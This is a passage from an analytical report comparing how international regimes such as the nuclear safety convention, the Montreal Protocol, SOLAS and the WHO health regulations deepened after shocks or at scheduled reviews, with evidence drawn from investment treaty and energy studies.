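Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994. It requires each member to pass safety laws, license its plants and keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Members must review their existing plants, make all "reasonably practicable" improvements urgently, and plan to shut down any plant they cannot bring up to standard. But they may consider energy supply and economic costs when setting the shutdown date, which gives governments with old reactors a lot of discretion.

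The drafters wanted some kind of verification, but they had also agreed that safety was a national responsibility. They resolved this by arguing that a country's own interest in avoiding accidents would be stronger than any outside control, and that other governments could strengthen this interest by asking awkward questions. They based the procedure on reviews that the IAEA and nuclear operators already carried out. The operators' reviews came from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry had founded after Chernobyl and modelled on the American institute set up after Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but the response to it supplied part of the method for one fifteen years later.

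In principle, members meet at least every three years. For the most recent meeting, in April 2026, they had to submit national reports by 1 September 2025, send each other written questions by mid-December and answer them by mid-March. They asked over 5,400 questions. Seven mixed groups of countries then discussed the reports in Vienna, and each group agreed by consensus on its findings for each country. Members cannot punish a country for a bad report, and they can settle disputes only by consultation.

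It is hard to say how much safety this has produced. The IAEA lawyers who surveyed the first three meetings for the Nuclear Energy Agency argued that openness and participation had improved and that early pessimism had been "proven ill-founded", but they were describing their own employer's system. In 2005 the meeting concluded that every party attending was in compliance. The rule is so general that most parties would be expected to comply, which is the problem Downs and colleagues identified with good compliance records. According to NTI, the meeting of April 2011 also found a high degree of compliance, less than a month after the Fukushima disaster.

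### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl.

This time, members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety already had a meeting scheduled for 4 to 14 April. There they expressed condolences, promised to re-examine their plants and arranged an extra meeting for August 2012. Political leaders at first wanted more. Russia's president, Dmitri Medvedev, called for new international agreements on safety standards, and his government wanted the IAEA's standards to become mandatory. The leaders of the European Commission and the European Council asked for a stronger convention. In May the G8 said governments should consider strengthening the safety and notification conventions.

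IAEA members instead adopted an action plan covering twelve areas, including international law. Liou reports in *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes*, based on interviews with IAEA officials, that the main emphasis in that area was on carrying out existing treaties and strengthening liability rules.

Switzerland proposed amending the convention's provisions on design and construction so that the aim of preventing long-term contamination outside a plant would apply to existing reactors as well as new ones. Members can adopt an amendment by consensus at a review meeting. If they cannot agree, two thirds of them can refer it to a diplomatic conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of all the parties. At the review meeting of March and April 2014, members agreed to call such a conference.

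The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and didn't adopt the amendment. Members unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead, so there was no vote to identify the amendment's opponents. Press reports at the time named the United States as the leading opponent. American officials argued that ratification would take many years and leave members with different duties in the meantime. Supporters of the amendment suspected that the United States was more concerned about the cost of refitting old reactors. Both motives are plausible. The amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, so the concern about different duties had a real basis.

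The declaration contains principles for the design, siting and construction of new plants. For existing plants, it calls for periodic safety assessments to identify improvements. The countries that adopted it also promised to reflect these principles in their reports for the next review. The content was close to what Switzerland wanted, but the declaration is not legally binding.

As section four describes, a two-thirds rule let supporters of stronger chemical weapons checks win against determined opposition. Switzerland's supporters had a comparable rule but did not use it successfully. Either they lacked the votes, or they saw little point in outvoting countries that could then decline to ratify.

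A smaller group of states, the EU, made the convention's obligations mandatory for plants in its member states through a directive adopted in 2009, before Fukushima. It tightened the directive in 2014.

### What later meetings did with the declaration

Members first reported on the Vienna Declaration at the 2017 review meeting. The pandemic delayed the next one, and at a combined meeting in 2023, members reaffirmed the declaration and agreed that its principles should continue to guide them.

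The latest meeting ran from 13 to 24 April 2026. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives the declaration one paragraph, in which members recall the commitment of 2023 and note that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with it. Eleven years after adopting the declaration, members had not made it binding. Their decisions at the meeting were about procedure, such as an editorial review of the guidelines, a survey on how well the process works, and a future discussion of which new reactor types the convention should cover.

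Attendance is a growing problem. Of the 98 parties, 11 stayed away, 13 submitted no report and 33 asked no written questions. Nearly all the countries that sent no report have no nuclear power plants, so the missing reports are less damaging than they appear. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, submitted a report but did not answer the written questions it received. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, is not a party.

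The war in Ukraine was the harder test. Russia had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and claimed jurisdiction over it in its national report. EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a joint statement by Euratom and every EU member except Hungary, condemned the claim. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) warned that such reporting could undermine the entire review process. Members still agreed on a summary, unlike the 2022 NPT conference, which failed over the same plant. They did so by recording that "one Contracting Party" had lost control of an installation and putting the objections in a footnote and a separate report. The next meeting is due in April 2029.

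### Which explanation fits best

Harm across borders could explain why some accidents led to treaties and others did not. Three Mile Island harmed almost nobody outside Pennsylvania, Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, and Fukushima did most of its damage in Japan. But cross-border harm explains why governments wanted an agreement better than it explains what they agreed to. Chernobyl's neighbours complained about unsafe reactors and uncompensated losses, yet the fallout did not quickly lead to rules on reactor safety or make the Soviet Union pay compensation.

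Gaps in the existing rules are a better guide to what governments agreed after each accident. In 1986 no general treaty obliged a government to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident, and the gap was obvious. By 2011 governments had a duty to notify, and a convention required in general terms that plants be safe, but nothing clearly obliged them to bring old reactors up to a modern standard. Switzerland pointed to this gap and governments still left it open, so an obvious gap is not enough to produce a new rule.

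Having a text ready partly explains why some agreements came faster than others. The 1986 negotiators already had the guidelines to work from, while the Swiss amendment reached a review meeting only three years after Fukushima, when the alarm had faded. But the drafters of the safety convention also had a text ready, and they still took two years because they disagreed about how much of it should be binding, and on whom.

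The burden on states with reactors, in money and in lost control, seems to be the strongest explanation of what became binding. Warning neighbours is nearly free, and governments agreed to it within months. Upgrading old plants is expensive, and governments accepted it in 1994 only in loose wording, which they refused to tighten in 2015. Control mattered in 1986, when the nuclear-weapon states kept accidents with weapons out of the treaty for reasons of national security. Medvedev's call for binding standards fits this explanation less well, since Russia still ran reactors of the Chernobyl type. But such a call commits a government to very little until there is a text to accept or reject.

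The pattern does not support the idea that governments simply learn how dangerous reactors are and act on that knowledge. After Chernobyl, countries with other reactor designs could tell themselves that its lessons did not apply to them. Moser remarked that hardly any other country had authorised that type of reactor, and that plants in countries such as France and West Germany had the protective shell that Chernobyl lacked. Fukushima was much harder to dismiss, because its reactors were of an American design in a rich country with experienced regulators. If beliefs about reactor danger determined what governments did, Fukushima should have led to more binding law than Chernobyl did.

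Perhaps governments had already made the easy improvements after Chernobyl. This explanation is hard to separate from one based on the burden on governments, because the easy improvements are the least burdensome. One partial test is the threshold for reporting accidents. Lowering it would have placed little burden on governments in 1986, when they rejected the idea, or in 2011, when the G8 suggested revisiting the convention that sets it. The convention's text has not changed since 1986, so at least one easy improvement remained after Chernobyl, and a second disaster did not bring it about. Governments did make smaller changes at ordinary meetings without any treaty amendment, such as the rule that the IAEA publishes each national report after the review unless the government concerned objects.

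Fukushima's clearest legal effect may have been to help bring an existing treaty into force. Governments adopted the convention on supplementary compensation in 1997, as a late response to Chernobyl, but it had too few members to take effect until Japan joined in 2015.

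## Treaties built to be revised: ozone, shipping and health

The Swiss amendment to the nuclear safety convention would have bound only the states that ratified it. Treaties on ozone, shipping and health have procedures that avoid this weakness. A stricter ozone limit can bind every member within months, and a new shipping or health rule binds each member that does not reject it by a set date.

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest case for scheduled review. It is therefore worth checking with some care whether shocks were behind its success.

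### How members tighten the Montreal Protocol

At least a year before the assessment held every four years, members appoint panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, which have a year to report. Members can then tighten existing limits by an adjustment. Under the rules printed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the secretariat must circulate any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. Members must exhaust every effort to reach consensus before they vote.

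Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the members voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few industrial countries used most of the CFCs, so together they could block any adjustment. In 1990 members kept the two-thirds rule but replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. If 80 developing and 40 industrial countries vote, a proposal needs 80 votes, including at least 41 from developing countries and 21 from industrial ones, so neither group can impose a limit on the other.

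In practice, members have agreed on adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still matter, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to bargain over the terms than to block. Russia did not have this reason to bargain in the talks on biological weapons.

Members also cannot easily escape an adjustment. The protocol allows no reservations, so a member cannot exempt itself from one rule while keeping the others. A member can leave the treaty, but only after four years under its limits and with a year's notice.

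A new chemical needs an amendment instead. Members agreed to both adjustments and an amendment at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments took effect just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took more than 25 months to come into force, and a year after that only 65 members had ratified it.

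The London Amendment also dealt with the cost to poorer countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could already delay their cuts by ten years. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) shows that members added a Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching to other chemicals. Industrial countries finance it in proportion to their UN dues. The text says that poorer countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology they receive. If a country cannot meet its limits because the help has fallen short, it can notify the secretariat, and the other members cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem.

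In the earlier example of four states, the three willing states could have offered the fourth this kind of payment. China and India stayed out in 1987 but joined after the fund was created, China in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund may not be the only reason countries joined, because trade bans were also making it harder to stay out. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member could keep trading only if a meeting of the members found that it complied with the limits and had reported its data. The bans reduced the incentive to free-ride, since a country that refused the treaty could no longer buy CFCs from members.

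### One target, tightened twice

Take an industrial country that consumed 100 units of the main CFCs in 1986. Its limits changed at two meetings within five years:

| Where members agreed the limit | Limit in 1996 | Limit in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 80 | 50 |
| London, June 1990 | 50 | 0 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 1987 wording in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the cut to 50 percent was automatic. Members could stop it only by a two-thirds vote of states that also accounted for at least two thirds of the relevant total. A deadlock would therefore have left the stricter rule in place, whereas in most negotiations it leaves the weaker one.

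The zero target had exceptions. Members could permit uses they agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers, and industrial countries could keep producing a limited amount for developing countries. These exceptions probably made the early date easier to accept.

Methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent, is a more direct example of what a review date can do. The London Amendment set its phase-out for 2005 and added that members "shall review, in 1992, the feasibility of a more rapid schedule". In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the phase-out to 1996. Between 1993 and the final ban, a country could have used a total of seven times its 1989 consumption under the London schedule, but only twice that consumption under the Copenhagen schedule. The new schedule bound only the countries that had accepted the London Amendment, because it was an adjustment, which can tighten only limits that a country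 already has.

Members regulated HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to ozone, in smaller steps. In 1990 they only required countries to report them. In 1992 they agreed to cap HCFC consumption from 1996 and end it by 2030. The cap was a country's 1989 HCFC use plus 3.1 percent of its 1989 CFC use. In 1995, after another round of assessments, they lowered the 3.1 percent to 2.8 percent, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. For a country that had used 1,000 units of CFCs and 50 of HCFCs in 1989, this would have lowered the cap from 81 units to 78. In 2007 members brought the main phase-out forward by ten years.

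Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that specialists at routine meetings will make small revisions like the 1995 change. The 2007 change is harder for the theory to explain, because it was substantial and few people outside the field noticed it.

### Was there a shock after all?

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on ozone on 22 March 1985. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their paper on the ozone hole in *Nature* that May. These dates don't fit well with UNEP's account, which puts the discovery of the hole before the treaties.

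The ozone hole could still have led to the protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987. But the Vienna conference had already passed a resolution asking for talks on a CFC protocol and a conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible. By the tests set out earlier, because the mandate and target date existed before the shock, they count against the claim that it was necessary.

The cause of the ozone hole was also unknown in 1987. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in air movement or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the talks had set the hole aside for this reason and had relied on models of slow, worldwide depletion. But negotiators knew of the public alarm, which may have made a 50 percent cut possible when governments might otherwise have settled for a freeze. The hole probably sped up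 the agreement and perhaps made the first limits stricter, but this is a judgement about motives that cannot be settled from the dates.

In March 1988, after the treaty was signed, an international panel organised by NASA concluded that chemicals made by people were the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone had thinned over the populated northern latitudes more than the models had predicted. A year later the European Community called for a complete phase-out by 2000, and in May 1989 governments meeting in Helsinki made a non-binding promise to do the same. The London meeting later made the phase-out legally binding.

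The London decision was partly a response to a shock, the panel's findings. But governments had scheduled their first assessment for 1990 when they wrote the protocol in 1987, before anyone had proved the cause of the ozone loss. The findings gave them a reason to abandon CFCs, and the treaty provided a date, expert panels and a procedure that bound every member within months. They might well have reached the same decision without the procedure, but it would have taken longer and applied to fewer countries.

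The main cause of the Copenhagen decision is less clear, because a new alarm, falling costs and impatient members were all present at once. In February 1992 NASA scientists reported alarming amounts of ozone-destroying chlorine over the Arctic, and President George H. W. Bush moved the American phase-out forward to the end of 1995. Panel reports also showed that substitutes were arriving faster than expected. Some governments had wanted to go faster from the start, and 13 of them had signed a separate declaration saying so in London in 1990.

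No comparable alarm preceded the adjustments of 1995, 1997 or 2007. In 1997 members again agreed adjustments alongside an amendment (United Nations, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1997). Defenders of the claim that shocks are necessary could attribute these later changes to the alarm of 1985–88, but it is almost impossible to disprove an effect said to last two decades.

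### Substitutes and industry

Another possible explanation is that governments banned CFCs because companies had already found something better to sell. The Option Space gives a version of this, in which industry had lobbied successfully against regulation for a decade and the ozone hole led to a treaty because "nearly everything" was ready by 1985, including profitable substitutes from DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs. It also lists the Multilateral Fund among the tools in the proposed treaty, but the fund, one of the best-known parts of the solution, came from a later meeting in 1990.

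DuPont's record also suggests that substitutes were less ready than is often claimed. In 1986 the company said it could have alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after the NASA panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It seems to have expected to manage in a regulated market without yet having a finished product.

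DuPont's interests still mattered a great deal. With its size and strong research laboratory, DuPont could expect to do better than small rivals once everyone had to change chemicals. American companies also wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, since the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. If DuPont had seen no prospect of selling substitutes, it would probably have fought longer against the treaty, which the Reagan administration might then not have supported.

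Governments agreed the first CFC limits when alternatives were still mostly a forecast, which suggests that falling costs did not come first. The limits gave companies a reason to invest, and electronics firms then found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or stop cleaning them at all. Engineers from industry sat on the expert panels and could tell governments what had become feasible, and governments tightened the rule again. A modest first limit therefore helped make stricter ones possible. This probably works best where several companies can compete to supply the alternative.

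### Kigali

The protocol succeeded in getting companies to replace CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty did not cover HFCs, so members amended it in Rwanda in 2016.

In 2009, small island states threatened by rising seas proposed an HFC amendment to the ozone treaty, and governments needed seven years of meetings to agree on one. India and several Gulf states worried about the cost of new chemicals, about patents, and about air conditioning in very hot countries. Some governments also objected that an ozone treaty was the wrong place for climate policy. In 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on HFCs, which removed one of the largest obstacles.

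To address the remaining reluctance, the final text gives countries different timetables. Most industrial countries started cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85 percent reduction by 2036. China and most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80 percent. India and a few other hot countries have until 2028 to freeze theirs. The Multilateral Fund helps pay for the change.

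Kigali is the best counterexample to the idea that agreements deepen only after disasters. It did not follow an accident, exposed cheating or a sudden discovery, and scientists had long known that HFCs trap heat. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone". Kigali is compatible with that claim because members were extending a regime they already had, with a fund and thirty years of working relationships. The case also shows that scheduled review can be slow when a change falls outside the shortcut for listed chemicals. Members took seven years to agree a text, and some had still not ratified it nine years later.

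### Shipping: when silence counts as consent

The first convention on the safety of life at sea, known as SOLAS, followed the sinking of the liner *Titanic* in April 1912, which killed about 1,500 people. Governments signed it in London in January 1914. It required enough lifeboats for everyone aboard and a continuous radio watch on larger ships. The First World War prevented it from taking effect as planned. Governments wrote new versions in 1929, 1948 and 1960.

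The 1960 version was slow to amend. A change took effect only after two thirds of the member states had formally accepted it, which meant paperwork, and often legislation, in each country. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, points out that such a rule could require more acceptances to amend a convention than to bring it into force. For example, a treaty that took effect with 15 ratifications and grew to 90 members would need 60 acceptances for an amendment. Each new member therefore makes change harder, even if it does not object.

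The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. A committee open to all member states adopts a technical amendment by a two-thirds majority, and the amendment takes effect unless enough governments object within a fixed period, normally two years and at least one. According to the wording reproduced by i-law, a maritime law database, objections block an amendment if they come from more than a third of the member states, or from states whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. If there are too few objections to block the amendment, a government that objected can still exempt itself from it.

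SOLAS had 148 members when the port security rules described below took effect. The old procedure would have required 99 of them to accept a change. Under the new one, a change would have taken effect unless 50 of them objected, or fewer if the objectors included the great shipping nations. Most governments that fail to ratify a technical amendment don't oppose it but have more urgent business, and their inaction no longer blocks it. Changes to the treaty's main articles still need explicit acceptance, so negotiators who want a rule to be easy to revise should put it in an annex.

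This routine procedure can speed up the response to a shock. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after leaving with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Thirteen months later the committee required indicators on the bridge to show whether such doors were shut, and the rule took effect in October 1989.

Two acts of terrorism allow a closer comparison. In October 1985 Palestinian hijackers seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* and killed a passenger. According to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, the agency issued voluntary guidelines in 1986 and started work that November on a treaty against violent acts at sea, which a conference in Rome adopted in March 1988. As a new treaty, it needed ratification, and it came into force only in 1992, more than six years after the hijacking.

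After the attacks of 11 September 2001, IMO members called in November for a review of all security measures and scheduled a conference for December 2002. The maritime safety committee drafted a security code at two sessions, according to the conference resolution published by Likumi.lv, the Latvian legislation website. The conference adopted the code as part of SOLAS, and it took effect on 1 July 2004, less than three years after the attacks. SOLAS allowed no extension of that deadline. The code requires governments to assess the risks to their ports and approve security plans for ships and port facilities.

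Both the attacks and the tacit acceptance procedure helped bring the binding code into force. The 1986 guidelines had been in place for fifteen years without becoming binding, and there would have been no pressure to change that without the attacks. If the code had needed ratifications instead of tacit acceptance, it might have been delayed for years. The attacks only sped up the requirement to fit ships with automatic identification equipment, because members had already agreed to it and the conference just shortened the timetable.

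The comparison with 1985 is imperfect. The 1988 treaty dealt with prosecuting and extraditing criminals, which could not have gone into a technical annex to SOLAS. The 2001 attacks were also far larger, and the United States wanted quick results. In November 2002 Congress passed a port security law that covered foreign ships in American waters, so shipowners would have had to prepare for it whatever IMO members decided.

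IMO has no authority to monitor compliance or impose penalties, so other governments do most of the checking. A port state can inspect a foreign ship and can detain it, expel it or refuse it entry if it has no valid security certificate. This gives shipowners a commercial reason to comply that members of the nuclear safety convention do not have. According to IMO figures reported by MarineLink (2004), more than 86 percent of ships and 69 percent of port facilities had approved security plans on the day the code took effect. Governments supplied those figures, and an approved plan does not guarantee a secure port, but the percentages are high for a code that had existed for only 19 months.

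### Health: a slow revision and a fast virus

The International Health Regulations are the main global rules on the spread of disease. Unusually, once the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all World Health Organization (WHO) members, has adopted regulations, they bind every member that does not reject them within a set time.

By the 1990s the regulations required governments to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments also had a strong reason not to report outbreaks, since neighbours could respond by banning trade and travel. In 1995 the Assembly asked for a revision. The staff tested a system in which doctors would report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, and dropped it because it was hard to use. Drafts circulated, but the revision had no deadline that mattered to ministers, and after seven years it was still unfinished.

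SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in late 2002. Local officials said little about it publicly until February 2003, shortly before travellers carried it abroad. In May 2003, with the outbreak still under way, the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish the revision. The Assembly adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

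The new rules were much stricter. A government must notify the WHO of any event that may be an international health emergency, whatever the disease, within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also use reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, so a government can no longer prevent discussion of an outbreak just by staying silent. The Option Space correctly says that this revision stayed within existing frameworks and created no new binding treaty, but that description understates the change, because the regulations were already binding law.

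This is the clearest case so far of a shock speeding up a revision. The mandate to revise and much of the thinking about reporting more than three diseases existed eight years before SARS. Once the outbreak had shown governments what was missing, they finished in only two years. At its earlier pace, the revision could easily have lasted into the 2010s, though nobody can know how long it would have taken.

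The next large shock, Ebola, changed much less. It killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. Critics blamed the WHO for declaring an emergency too late, and experts called for better preparation, but governments did not make the regulations stricter. The main problems were weak health systems and slow decisions, which a new reporting duty would not have fixed.

After COVID-19 emerged, WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new pandemic agreement, and they later decided to amend the regulations at the same time. In 2022 they shortened the waiting period before future amendments take effect from two years to one. Members adopted the main amendments in June 2024, after the emergency had ended. These created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They took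 effect for most members in September 2025.

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It covers prevention, research, supply chains and the sharing of medical products, but it is an ordinary treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. The choice of procedure therefore affected how quickly each COVID-19 reform could change anyone's duties:

| Procedure | A government that does nothing is | How a government can stay out | Example, from adoption to force |
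|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | Bound | By leaving the treaty | London, 1990: 8 months |
| Ozone amendment | Not bound | By not ratifying | London, 1990: 25 months |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | Bound | By objecting in time | Port security code, 2002: 19 months |
| Health Regulations | Bound | By rejecting in time | Amendments of 2024: 15 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not bound | By not ratifying | Needs 60 ratifications |

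The hardest dispute concerned pathogen samples. Developing countries are often the first to find a dangerous virus, and they do not want to hand over samples and genetic data and then be the last to get vaccines. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for this reason in 2007. Countries with large drug industries want quick access to samples without conditions that might discourage research. The agreement outlines an exchange in which participating companies would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that donated. But members left the details to an annex they had not yet written.

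States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the unfinished annex. Members set the May 2026 Assembly as the target for completing it. The agreement binds no one until it takes effect, 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

The United States has stayed out of both reforms. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump announced that the country would leave the WHO and stop negotiating on the agreement. In July 2025 his administration formally rejected the 2024 amendments, as the regulations allow. The withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. American drug companies could still sign contracts with the WHO under the planned exchange, but their government would have no duty to help.

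The Option Space suggests that the quarrel over whether the COVID-19 virus came from a market or a laboratory was one barrier to the kind of quick cooperation that followed Chernobyl. This may help to explain why governments accepted so little outside investigation of outbreaks. It explains the missing annex less well, because the dispute over the annex is about who gets vaccines and who pays, and would exist even if everyone agreed on the origin. COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, and hardly any government needed persuading that pandemics are dangerous. Members wrote into the agreement that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

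## What studies of many agreements find

A case history can suggest why an agreement deepened, but not how often shocks or scheduled reviews succeed, because people mostly write histories of agreements that changed. Suppose ten agreements deepened, eight after a shock and two at a scheduled review. Shocks then look four times as effective. But someone goes back and counts every occasion on which each route could have worked:

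| Route | Occasions | Deepenings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks | 80 | 8 | 10 percent |
| Scheduled reviews | 20 | 2 | 10 percent |

Shocks and scheduled reviews each led to a deepening one time in ten, and shocks led to more deepenings only because there were more of them. These rates are uncertain because the numbers are small. Two more successful reviews would double the rate for reviews.

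Shocks are also much harder to count accurately than reviews. A conference that achieves nothing still has a date and usually leaves a record of the disagreement, but an accident that no government acted on may not appear in the diplomatic record. If a researcher finds all 20 reviews but only 40 of the 80 shocks, including all eight that led to deeper agreements, shocks seem to work 20 percent of the time instead of 10. Undercounting will usually make shocks look more effective than they are. The definition of a shock can create the same bias. Manulak (2022), in *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics*, observes that a large institutional change often serves as "the proof that a shock is indeed a shock".

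A full count would also include ordinary years for comparison and separate the shocks that came just before a review from the rest, to see whether shocks and reviews work better together. Nobody can yet make this count for international institutions in general because, as Manulak says, no comprehensive list of their changes exists. Researchers have instead studied single fields where they could see some of the failures as well as the successes.

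### Governments that were sued

The closest thing to a measured shock comes from investment treaties, which have little to do with safety. In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors. An investor who thinks the host government has broken this promise can usually bring a claim in binding arbitration. Each claim has a date and directly affects only one government, so researchers can compare governments that have faced claims with those that haven't. The list of claims also doesn't depend on what governments did afterwards. Investors had brought 608 known cases by the end of 2014.

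Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the claim hits*, found that developing countries often ignored the risks of investment treaties until an investor brought a claim against them. After a claim, a government became significantly less likely to sign new treaties. They explain this with bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited attention and information. In experiments, people tend to ignore unlikely but severe risks unless they can recall a vivid example, and governments seem to do the same.

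This doesn't fit well with the idea that governments update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the earlier invented example, an accident anywhere should raise a government's estimate of the danger. Similarly, a government should reconsider its investment treaties when a neighbour with a similar treaty loses a case, but many waited until they faced a case themselves. If governments treat safety risks the same way, an accident will mostly move the states that suffer from it, which seriously limits what a shock can do when every state has to agree. Chernobyl moved many governments at once partly because its fallout reached their countries too.

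Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, asked why governments renegotiate some treaties and not others. Using their own data on renegotiated treaties, they found robust support for one explanation, that arbitration teaches governments what they have actually promised.

Even so, most treaties stayed as they were. There are more than 3,000 international investment agreements, and *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel 2019) reports that governments had renegotiated or terminated about 300 of them.

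Wanting to change a treaty is also not enough to change it. Huikuri (2023), in *Constraints and Incentives*, followed investment treaties over time and found that a change in bargaining power relative to the treaty partner was an important factor in whether a weaker state could renegotiate or leave. So a weak state may learn from a bad experience with a treaty and still be unable to change or leave it.

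These results are good evidence that a sudden bad experience makes governments reconsider a treaty, but not that it makes them want a deeper one. A government that is sued learns that its duty costs more than it thought, which raises $c$ in the earlier formula. After a reactor accident, governments learn that a safety rule is worth more than they thought, which raises $p$. Governments that signed fewer treaties after a claim took on fewer duties. This resembles the fur seal case, in which bad news about the seals gave people a reason to abandon the agreement.

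Governments also don't face claims at random. A new government that nationalises foreign companies is likely to face claims, and it may also want to leave its treaties for the same political reasons. The change in policy would then have caused both the claims and any withdrawal. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but political intentions are hard to measure. None of these results concern scheduled reviews.

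### Oil prices and energy institutions

Energy is a field closer to security, and several overlapping organisations deal with the international oil trade. Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex*, expected these organisations to change only when powerful states were intensely dissatisfied. They measured dissatisfaction mainly by the oil price. Importing countries are unhappy when it is high, exporting countries are unhappy when it is low, and both can accept a price in between. They counted new organisations, important new members and major internal restructuring as institutional change.

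They divided the years from 1965 to 2010 into eight periods:

| Period | Oil price or event | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–72 | Low | Exporters act | Exporters took control of output and prices from oil companies |
| 1973–81 | High | Importers act | International Energy Agency and a Latin American energy body founded |
| 1982–87 | Falling or low | Exporters act | Little change |
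| 1988–90 | Moderate | No change | No change |
| 1991–94 | Soviet collapse | General realignment | Two new institutions, and new members for existing ones |
| 1995–98 | Low, with a sharp fall in 1998 | Exporters act | OPEC, the exporters' organisation, made an output deal with Russia and others |
| 1999–2002 | Moderate | No change | No change |
| 2003–10 | Mostly high | Importers act | New bodies for renewable energy and energy efficiency |

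The expectation held in seven of eight periods. To explain the exception, they suggest that OPEC could not agree on reforms in the 1980s partly because two of its most important members, Iran and Iraq, were at war with each other. They conclude that dissatisfaction is necessary for change but not sufficient.

Seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Colgan and colleagues drew the periods knowing what had happened in them. They say they are interpreting history, not testing hypotheses. The claim that change needs dissatisfaction rests on the two moderate periods, which make up only 7 of the 46 years. Colgan and colleagues also count the Latin American body as support for the argument, although they note that governments had been discussing it for months before the oil embargo of October 1973.

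A new organisation does not always mean a deeper agreement, either. The International Energy Agency was clearly deep, because its members had to keep oil reserves equal to 60 days of their net imports, and soon 90. But the energy efficiency partnership of 2008 explicitly left out standards and targets, and the renewable energy agency gathers knowledge and gives advice. The table also leaves out a useful reform from the quiet 1980s. The International Energy Agency's original oil-sharing scheme applied only to shortfalls of at least 7 percent. At an ordinary meeting in 1984, when prices were falling and importers were content, officials on its governing board agreed on a procedure for releasing reserves in smaller disruptions, without changing the treaty.

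In the energy case, the best evidence on how shocks and schedules combine is the number of energy commitments made at summits of the main industrial democracies. Their leaders have met every year since 1975, in the group that became the G7 and later the G8, so the schedule stayed the same while oil prices changed. They made 74 energy commitments at the four summits from 1978 to 1981, but only 6 at the nine from 1982 to 1990. In 2005 and 2006, when oil prices were rising again, they made 77 and 108.

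A yearly meeting alone thus produced almost nothing for nine years, but when leaders were worried about oil, they already had a place to act. The figures count promises without weighing how much each demanded, so they measure attention better than depth. They also give reason to doubt that a burst of attention leaves a lasting schedule behind. At the 1979 summit, the leaders set a ceiling on oil imports for 1985 and appointed a group to review progress periodically. Three years later, almost none of their commitments concerned energy. Falling prices had also removed much of the problem, so this is weak evidence against such reviews, but it doesn't support the hope that they keep leaders interested.

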